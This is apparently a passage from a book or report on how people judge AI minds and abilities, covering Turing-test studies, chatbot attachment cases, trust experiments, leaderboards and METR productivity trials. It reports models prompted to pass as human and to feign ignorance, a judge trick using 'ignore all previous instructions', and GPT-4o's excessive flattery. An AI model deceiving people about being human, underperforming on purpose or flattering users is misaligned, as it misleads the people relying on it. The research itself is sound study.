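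Forty years later, Eugene Goostman's developers used a similar excuse, giving the chatbot the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who spoke English as a second language. At a Royal Society event in London in June 2014, 10 of 30 judges took it for a human after five-minute text conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

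The program mostly matched patterns, changed the subject and made jokes. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4". A judge expecting an adult would find that answer damning, but it could pass as a cheeky teenager's. A third of the judges believed Goostman was human, although the program could not have done any job. The announcement was reported much more widely than the score.

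### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, to see whether it would produce discriminatory language. Although he knew he was talking to a language model, he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He told the Washington Post in June 2022, "I know a person when I talk to it." Google placed him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

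LaMDA was far more capable than ELIZA. It could hold an open-ended conversation on nearly any subject, and when Lemoine asked what it was afraid of, it described a deep fear of being turned off. His impression was therefore based on more than a handful of templates. By Dennett's standard, there is more reason to attribute some beliefs to a system that stays coherent across many topics than to ELIZA.

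Lemoine's evidence that LaMDA had feelings was weak, though. Early in the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model that learns to continue conversations plausibly would tend to agree, and Google had earlier demonstrated the same model speaking as the planet Pluto. Lemoine had also edited the text together from several sessions. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. That may be true, but then LaMDA's answers followed the questioner's expectations in both conversations, and neither was good evidence about what it was like inside.

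Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and colleagues who agreed with Lemoine might have kept quiet after seeing what happened to him. Still, the statement gives some idea of how many people used the same system without reacting as he did, which case reports almost never include.

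### GPT-4o and companion chatbots

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users. Many objected strongly, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. One told the company that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

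GPT-4o could write software, interpret pictures and hold a spoken conversation, so this is not a case of people perceiving a mind in a system that lacked ability. But the protesters preferred it to a newer model that did better on OpenAI's tests, often because GPT-4o seemed warmer. Their loyalty depended more on the model's manner than on its ability. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering.

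The protests are hard to interpret as evidence about perceived minds. Some users complained that the change had broken their working routines, which is a reasonable complaint about any software. Others grieved without claiming that the model felt anything, as people do when they lose a house. When the company finally retired GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure leaves out people who had given up or moved to other products, but it suggests that the most visible group was small.

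Striking cases reveal little about how common strong feelings for chatbots are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that one in 100,000 comes to believe it loves them. That makes 1,000 people, enough to supply reporters with stories for years. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, news coverage might look much the same, since newspapers would still print only the most dramatic cases. Users who found the chatbot handy and thought no more about it don't write to journalists. To estimate the rate, researchers need to survey a random sample of users. The cases do support a different claim, that knowing a program is a program does not reliably prevent strong attachment to it.

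One of the most fully documented companion-chatbot cases bears on that claim. Character.AI, a company founded by two of the researchers behind LaMDA, lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months messaging one based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google later that year. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

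The character could keep up an affectionate role-play, remember some of what he had told it and answer at any hour, but it could not check on him or call anyone. According to the New York Times, which reported on his messages and journal, he knew there was no person on the other side, and the app displayed a reminder that the characters' words were made up. He still wrote that he was in love with the character.

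He wrote his journal and messages at the time, so they are better evidence of what he felt than a story told years later, like Weizenbaum's about his secretary. They are weaker evidence of what the chatbot caused. The public knows the case largely through a grieving parent's lawsuit, and the companies settled before a court could weigh the conversations against everything else in his life.

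## Turing tests and what their judges respond to

Unlike the case reports, a Turing test records a verdict from everyone who acts as a judge, and each verdict is right or wrong.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, introduced the original test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that answering it by looking at how people normally use the words would turn it into a question for an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he proposed a game instead.

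In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers usually have a judge try to tell a person from a machine instead.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the witness has to add 34,957 and 70,764, and answers 105,621 after about 30 seconds. The answer is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he later writes that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

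Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow, and a machine might fail because it thinks quite differently from a person. He replied that the unfairness wouldn't matter if some machine did play well. On his view, failing the test proves little, though passing it counts in a machine's favour.

### Turing's two forecasts

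Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

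People often mistake the 70% figure for a pass mark. The organisers of the 2014 event made this mistake when they announced that Eugene Goostman had passed after fooling a third of the judges. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the figure comes from a separate prediction, and that Turing's criterion was the comparison with the man.

Turing's prediction about educated opinion is an impression-based milestone, because it comes true when people change how they talk, whatever the machines can do. The obvious way to check it is an opinion poll, which is a little odd given that his paper begins by rejecting polls as a way to decide whether machines can think. But Turing was consistent, because he offered the prediction as a forecast about people, not a test of machines.

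### One witness or two

In a two-party Turing test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. Turing also mentions this version and compares it to oral examinations that show whether a student has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the person. If judges were guessing, it would be about 50%.

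Two-party scores are harder to interpret because a judge may be inclined to call everyone human or everyone a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public two-party test online in which judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7% of games. They took real people for people in only 66% of games, about 16 points more than GPT-4. ELIZA scored 22% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 20%.

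In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and can compare them directly. This version was much harder for machines to pass at first, and judges identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party result

The Turing test that most people now cite is reported in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

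Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and could type in both for up to five minutes. The judge then said which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

The machines were ELIZA, running a version of its therapist script, and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each language model received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge that it was human and background information such as recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama also played some games with a longer "persona" prompt, which had instructions to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

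| Machine | Win rate, all judges | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, judges picked it over the real person nearly three times in four. Turing's forecast for five-minute tests has therefore come true, about 25 years late. Even when GPT-4.5 and Llama had only the basic prompt, judges were right less than 70% of the time, the threshold in his forecast. Turing also underestimated the storage needed. He expected a billion binary digits to be enough, but this version of Llama has 405 billion parameters. The press treated the result as a milestone, and The Week reported it under the headline *AI has passed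 the Turing test* (Rao, 2026).

A machine usually passes a Turing test if judges do no better than guessing, but judges who weren't paying attention would do no better than guessing with any machine. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges told ELIZA from a person about three times in four, so most of them were paying attention.

A win rate of 73% doesn't quite make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person, though, because the judges evidently noticed some difference between it and the human witnesses and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen raise this point themselves, but reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another. They argue that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A student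 who writes in careful, complete sentences may fit a judge's idea of an AI better than a machine told to use slang.

### Manner counted for more than ability

Two comparisons in the table matter most for defining AGI. One is between GPT-4.5 with and without the persona prompt, which raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. This longer prompt told the model what sort of person to play, and there is no reason to think that this made it better at law, accounting or any other paid work.

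Changing the test conditions can also raise a score on a test of ability, as a better harness did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But the harness led to more solved puzzles, which is what the test was meant to count, whereas the persona prompt in the Turing test only made the model more convincing as a person.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs some kind of instructions, including ELIZA's script, and a language model without any prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. This is a fair defense of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it doesn't make the win rate a measure of GPT-4.5's ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

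Newer models may be able to write their own prompts for passing as human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described a Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt for the machine's part. Its prompt called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations, occasional inconsistencies and no lists, with the stated aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful". With that prompt, the model passed a three-party test in Finnish. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which they acknowledge may have helped.

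GPT-4o is far more able than ELIZA, but it won 21% of the time and ELIZA won 23%. Even GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one wrote. GPT-4o probably scored low because of its manner. In an earlier two-party test, judges took it for a person 77% of the time when it had a persona prompt, though the two scores are hard to compare because the format changed.

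The judges' questions help explain these results. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judges explained their verdicts only by writing that they could "just tell", but the most common reasons were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), which judges mentioned far more often than anything the witness knew.

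Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but they seldom did either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models can answer such questions easily because their training data contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

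### The case for the test

Researchers usually measure AI with fixed sets of questions, and a model may do well on them because it saw similar questions in training. A Turing test is hard to prepare for because the judge can ask anything and follow up on weak answers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) contrasts the judge with software that looks for signs of AI writing in a finished essay and can't ask for more evidence.

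The Turing test also measures what Jones and Bergen call substitutability, which is whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This matters in practice because a machine that can do this might take over parts of jobs that consist of short written exchanges, and it might also be very good at fraud.

Passing a Turing test may require more competence than critics think. Sociologists have used the same game for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and outsiders often can't. Segersven and Henttonen note that second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. In a test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

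These arguments support the test as a judge *could* run it. A determined judge might spend five minutes using unfamiliar puzzles to check whether the witness could learn and apply a new rule, and a pass against many such judges would be good evidence of ability. But the judges in Jones and Bergen's study mostly asked about hobbies, and a test without hard questions doesn't measure whether the machine can answer them.

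### Short chats

Jones and Bergen ran a second pre-registered study in response to the objection that five minutes is too short to find a machine's weaknesses. In it, 205 people on Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, exchanging a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Tripling the time made the machines no easier to spot. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

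Segersven and Henttonen ran their games in May 2026, and each lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected Finnish judges to catch the model because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. But of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

This is weaker support for the models than the length of the games suggests. Participants spent part of the time answering someone else's questions, and judges asked a median of only five. The sample was also small, with 17 of 33 firm verdicts correct, so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 68%, which doesn't rule out judges being right two times in three. When a pass means "not significantly different from guessing", having fewer games makes it easier to pass. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5's 73%, which was significantly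 above 50% in both groups.

### Untrained judges

Another objection is that ordinary people are bad judges and experts would do better. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their age, how much they knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots. In their earlier 2024 study, however, people who knew more about language models or had played more games detected AI more accurately. The question remains open, and Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies recruit experts in AI or psychology, among others.

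Friends of the person being imitated are a kind of expert judge. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on the person's friends and colleagues. Judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When they chose between the system and a friend pretending to be that person, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds only a very large difference would have.

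Software did better than people on the same conversations, which is stronger evidence that the text contained clues most judges didn't use. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, had software pick the human chat in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's games. People had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89%, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%.

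The persona prompt also made the language models less accurate as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona and 59% when it had one, while human judges fell from 69% to 40%. The accuracy of GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, held steady. But it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which the two best language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues warn that the best machine judges are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on the witnesses' outputs.

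Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied the same question with written answers to short stories. They point out that judges can fail to spot a machine either because its text doesn't differ from a person's or because they overlook the differences. More than 3,800 people tried to tell human answers from those of GPT-4 or GPT-5. They found GPT-5's answers much harder to identify than GPT-4's, though they still did better than chance. GPT-5's answers were only somewhat more like human ones, since a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length could separate the two 92.5% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4's.

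However, machines aren't always better judges than people. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports tests in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 attempts. With recorded speech, according to *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%. People's lead there also suggests that passing in a text chat is little evidence of whether a machine would pass by voice. In writing and vision, the gap between people and AI is narrowing but hasn't closed for every task, according to *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), which reports 72,191 tests ranging from conversation to estimating colours.

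### Pretending to know less

A modern language model knows far more than any one person, so it has to hide much of what it knows to pass a Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's study, one of the most reliable reasons judges gave was that a witness didn't know something. One judge picked a witness as human because it had made a mistake. Turing anticipated this and thought a machine would make mistakes too. But it is strange that a machine can raise its score on a measure of intelligence by answering fewer questions correctly.

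Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In 1950 reasoning looked like the hardest part of seeming human, but computers have since become so good at it that judges no longer take it as a sign that they are talking to a person. They recommend treating the test as one kind of evidence about intelligence among several.

They also dispute the claim that models pass by using simple tricks such as slang and typing errors. They argue that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets, and that surface tricks alone can't achieve this. The Finnish results cast some doubt on this argument, since such tricks can help a machine a lot if judges look mainly at surface features. In 23 verdicts, judges in that study said they had picked a witness because it wrote in colloquial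 Finnish. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong, and in 6 the judge was undecided.

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 to judging intelligence by conversation. He imagined a machine that stored every sensible conversation of a given length and looked up each reply. It would pass the test without having any intelligence of its own. Nobody could build this machine because the number of possible conversations is far too large. A real machine that passes must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up replies, but passing doesn't show how general its ability is.

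### Using a pass as the milestone

If a contract defined AGI as a system that judges cannot tell from a person in a three-party test, Llama 3.1 would have met the definition in 2025 with one prompt and failed it with another. The definition would also rank GPT-5, which won 59% of its games, below the older GPT-4.5, which won 73%. This comparison isn't exact, since GPT-5's games were longer and Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt because it suited GPT-4.5 and Llama. A system that could do most human jobs would fail the test if its makers had trained it never to claim to be human.

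A pass might not last, either, because judges can learn. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a group game and voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round, and on the second day the pupils needed fewer rounds to find the AI. They had started to ask questions aimed at its known limitations. If adults improve similarly, a model that passed in 2025 could fail a few years later, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

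## Experiments on how manner and ability shape people's judgments of AI

The judge in a Turing test gives one verdict, which mixes how a witness writes, what it knows and what the judge expected. Experimenters can separate these by changing one thing about a chatbot or its description and asking people for several judgments.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, average age about 21, chat with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The chatbot always ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, but a hidden prompt changed how it behaved. For 58 participants, the prompt set the chatbot's warmth (traits such as friendliness and sincerity) and competence (traits such as skill, efficiency and confidence) at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For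 the other 57, it set the chatbot's cognitive empathy (grasping another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings).

Each participant saw all nine combinations of trait levels for their group and rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the ratings rose when the prompt changed a trait from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Humanlikeness | Trust | Usefulness |
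|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | not significant | not significant |

Competence made people trust the chatbot much more (Cohen's *d* = 0.72, where *d* compares a difference with the spread of the data) and find it far more useful, but it had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth had the largest effect on humanlikeness (*d* = 0.40). Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making a fairly friendly chatbot even friendlier would probably have little effect. The pattern fits the Turing tests, in which a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it better at paid work.

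In this experiment, however, the same model produced every version of the chatbot, and the prompt told it how competent to be, so the results don't show whether people would notice a difference between a weak model and a strong one. Two exchanges are also very few, and with 58 people the experiment could have missed a small effect of competence on humanlikeness. Kadambi and colleagues write that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their test for an interaction between warmth and competence was not significant (*p* = 0.154).

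Raising warmth to its maximum also increased the chatbot's competence rating by 0.40 points, and raising competence increased its warmth rating by 0.86. A friendly manner can therefore make a chatbot seem slightly more competent, much as a matching personality did for computers in the 1990s. People who discussed relationships or healthy living with the chatbot rated it as more human than people who discussed biology or history (4.09 versus 3.32 in the warmth and competence group), but no more competent or trustworthy.

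### Changing only the description

A chatbot's maker controls its manner, but people also hear about AI from advertisements, news and friends. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description alone could change how much mind people see in AI. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video.

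The videos corresponded to Dennett's three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

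People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The video mentioned only five of the 40 capacities, and the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out.

The companion video led people to see the most mind in the models, but its viewers gave the lowest average rating for trust in the models' outputs (4.31). Viewers of the tool video gave the highest (4.77).

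Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest effect, and people answered right after the video, when some may have repeated its message without believing it. But the experiment has an advantage over a chatbot study, because the videos described the same language models and so the technology did not differ between the groups. When two groups rate the same systems differently, at least one group must be wrong, about cognitive capacities as much as emotional ones.

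Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 604 new participants in August 2025 and found that the companion video had the same effect. However, ratings of the models' cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, although language models had improved in those nine months. The drop could be due to the AI effect or to greater familiarity with the models' mistakes. It could also be due to a change in recruitment, since the researchers screened the new sample by how often people used language models rather than by how much they said they knew about AI.

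### Crediting AI with intelligence or with feelings

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied whether people act on such beliefs. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest answer.

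The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These choices came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the advice. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants. When it contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

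People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the intelligence rating. People who credited it with more feelings switched slightly less often, though the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.042). Ratings of consciousness had almost no relationship with switching (a correlation of −0.10), but people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). A survey of trust alone would have suggested that seeing a chatbot as conscious makes people follow its advice, but their choices didn't show this.

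The study was correlational, so it can't show that believing in ChatGPT's intelligence caused people to follow its advice, since someone who likes computers might do both. Feelings also matter little in questions about population, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion could count for more in advice about relationships or mental health.

Still, three studies found that seeing something human or emotional in a chatbot is not closely related to trusting its answers. One experiment changed the chatbot's behaviour, another changed only its description, and the third study examined beliefs people already held. The difference between these two judgments is roughly the distinction between experience and agency.

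### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Trust in an AI's answers is useful only if it depends on whether the answers are right. In the population task, Colombatto and colleagues paired each participant with one of ten earlier players, some of whom gave better advice than others. The accuracy of this advice had no detectable correlation with how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was (0.05), even when they rated it after the task. People also did not become less willing to switch as they saw more wrong answers. But they had little chance to learn, because the only feedback was on whether they remembered ChatGPT's last choice, not on which country was larger.

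In their August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues gave people an easier cue. Participants answered eight hard questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from written answers by a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving there was possible and then that it was banned.

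People gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it contradicted itself. They agreed with it 71% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, but this difference was not significant. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer, so participants could not check the facts, but they could notice contradictions. Consistency is a sensible way to judge a stranger, but like fluency, it becomes a less useful signal as models improve.

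The videos made little difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the groups. But people who had watched the machine video were more sceptical of the self-contradictory answers, agreeing with them only 57% of the time.

### Predicting the next task from the last one

Someone who can tell that one answer is right still has to guess what else the system can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make this guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question that a person or a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked how they now expected that person or model to do on another question. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

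People generalised in consistent ways, but their generalisations were much more accurate about other people than about language models. As with chess, a machine can have one skill without the others that usually go with it in people. A language model may have learnt to solve a university physics problem from thousands of similar examples and still fail at something a child could do.

Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes did more harm. This can happen because a more capable model leads people to trust it with tasks it can't do. For example, a manager with 100 tasks might give an AI only those she is nearly sure it will get right. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so she gives it ten easy tasks, and it gets all ten right. A stronger model impresses her with a hard problem, so she gives it 80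 tasks, and it gets 74 right. If each mistake loses 20 times as much as a success gains, the weak model produces a net gain of 10 units and the strong one a net loss of 46, although the strong model could have done the ten easy tasks too.

The models in that study, including GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer ones fail less often on simple questions. But people would still have to know which questions the newer models get wrong, and they have fewer chances to find out when failures are rarer.

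### Rankings by vote

Many people read about a new model's place on a leaderboard before they try it. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), one of the best-known leaderboards, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings with a formula much like the one used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the chance that it wins a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes between the two.

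Votes have advantages over a fixed exam. Visitors ask about things they want to know, developers cannot train on questions nobody has asked yet, and users are the best judges of which answer was more pleasant to read. The site's founders reported in 2024 that ordinary voters and expert checkers usually preferred the same answer.

But voters can judge an answer only by what they notice. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji gave ordinary and expert judges answers that contained deliberate flaws. Judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than short answers because a judge has to know the fact or look it up.

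A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a leaderboard. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of prompts and model B on 20%, and voters notice one wrong answer in five. If they notice an error in only one answer, they vote for the other. Otherwise they vote on style and choose B 60% of the time. Voters then notice an error in A's answer alone about 1.9% of the time and in B's alone about 3.9% of the time, so style decides the other 94.2% of votes. B wins 0.019 + 0.6 × 0.942, or about 58% of the votes, and scores about 59 Elo points above A, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

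In August 2024 the site's operators began publishing a second set of ratings that adjusted for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that had ranked near the top, fell, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rose. These changes show that the ranking depended partly on presentation. They don't prove that style had outweighed accuracy, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

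In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena with long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public ranked around 32nd when the site added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

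A vote-based leaderboard measures people's impressions of models, although its precise scores make it look like a test of ability. A definition of AGI that relied on first place on such a leaderboard would therefore be based on impressions, even if the ranking drew on millions of votes.

### The developers who thought they were faster

Most of these judges spent a few minutes with a system and had little at stake. People who use AI for hours in their own profession might judge it better. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in an experiment with experienced programmers.

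Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose tasks that suited AI after learning they could use it.

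The researchers compared average task times with and without AI, adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed the figure was 80. The measured figure was 119, with a plausible range of 102 to 139. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers were even further off, predicting about 61 minutes.

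The developers reported the measured times themselves, task by task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. Screen recordings were used to check for cheating and to see how they worked. The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time whether or not they could use AI. But to judge a speed-up, they had to compare a task they had done with an imagined version of the same task.

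The recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the work feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort contributed to the slowdown.

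The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools and 16 developers who knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other programmers or later models. Their more lasting finding is that direct experience did not correct the developers' beliefs. After dozens of hours with the tools, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

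### Measuring later tools

METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The results favoured AI but were uncertain. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took new recruits 4% less time with AI, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

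By then many developers refused to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

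Asking people is easier but brings back the original problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI to produce things that would have taken days by hand but aren't very important, such as an attractive dashboard for data nobody else needs to see.

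Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learnt to correct their impressions, or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

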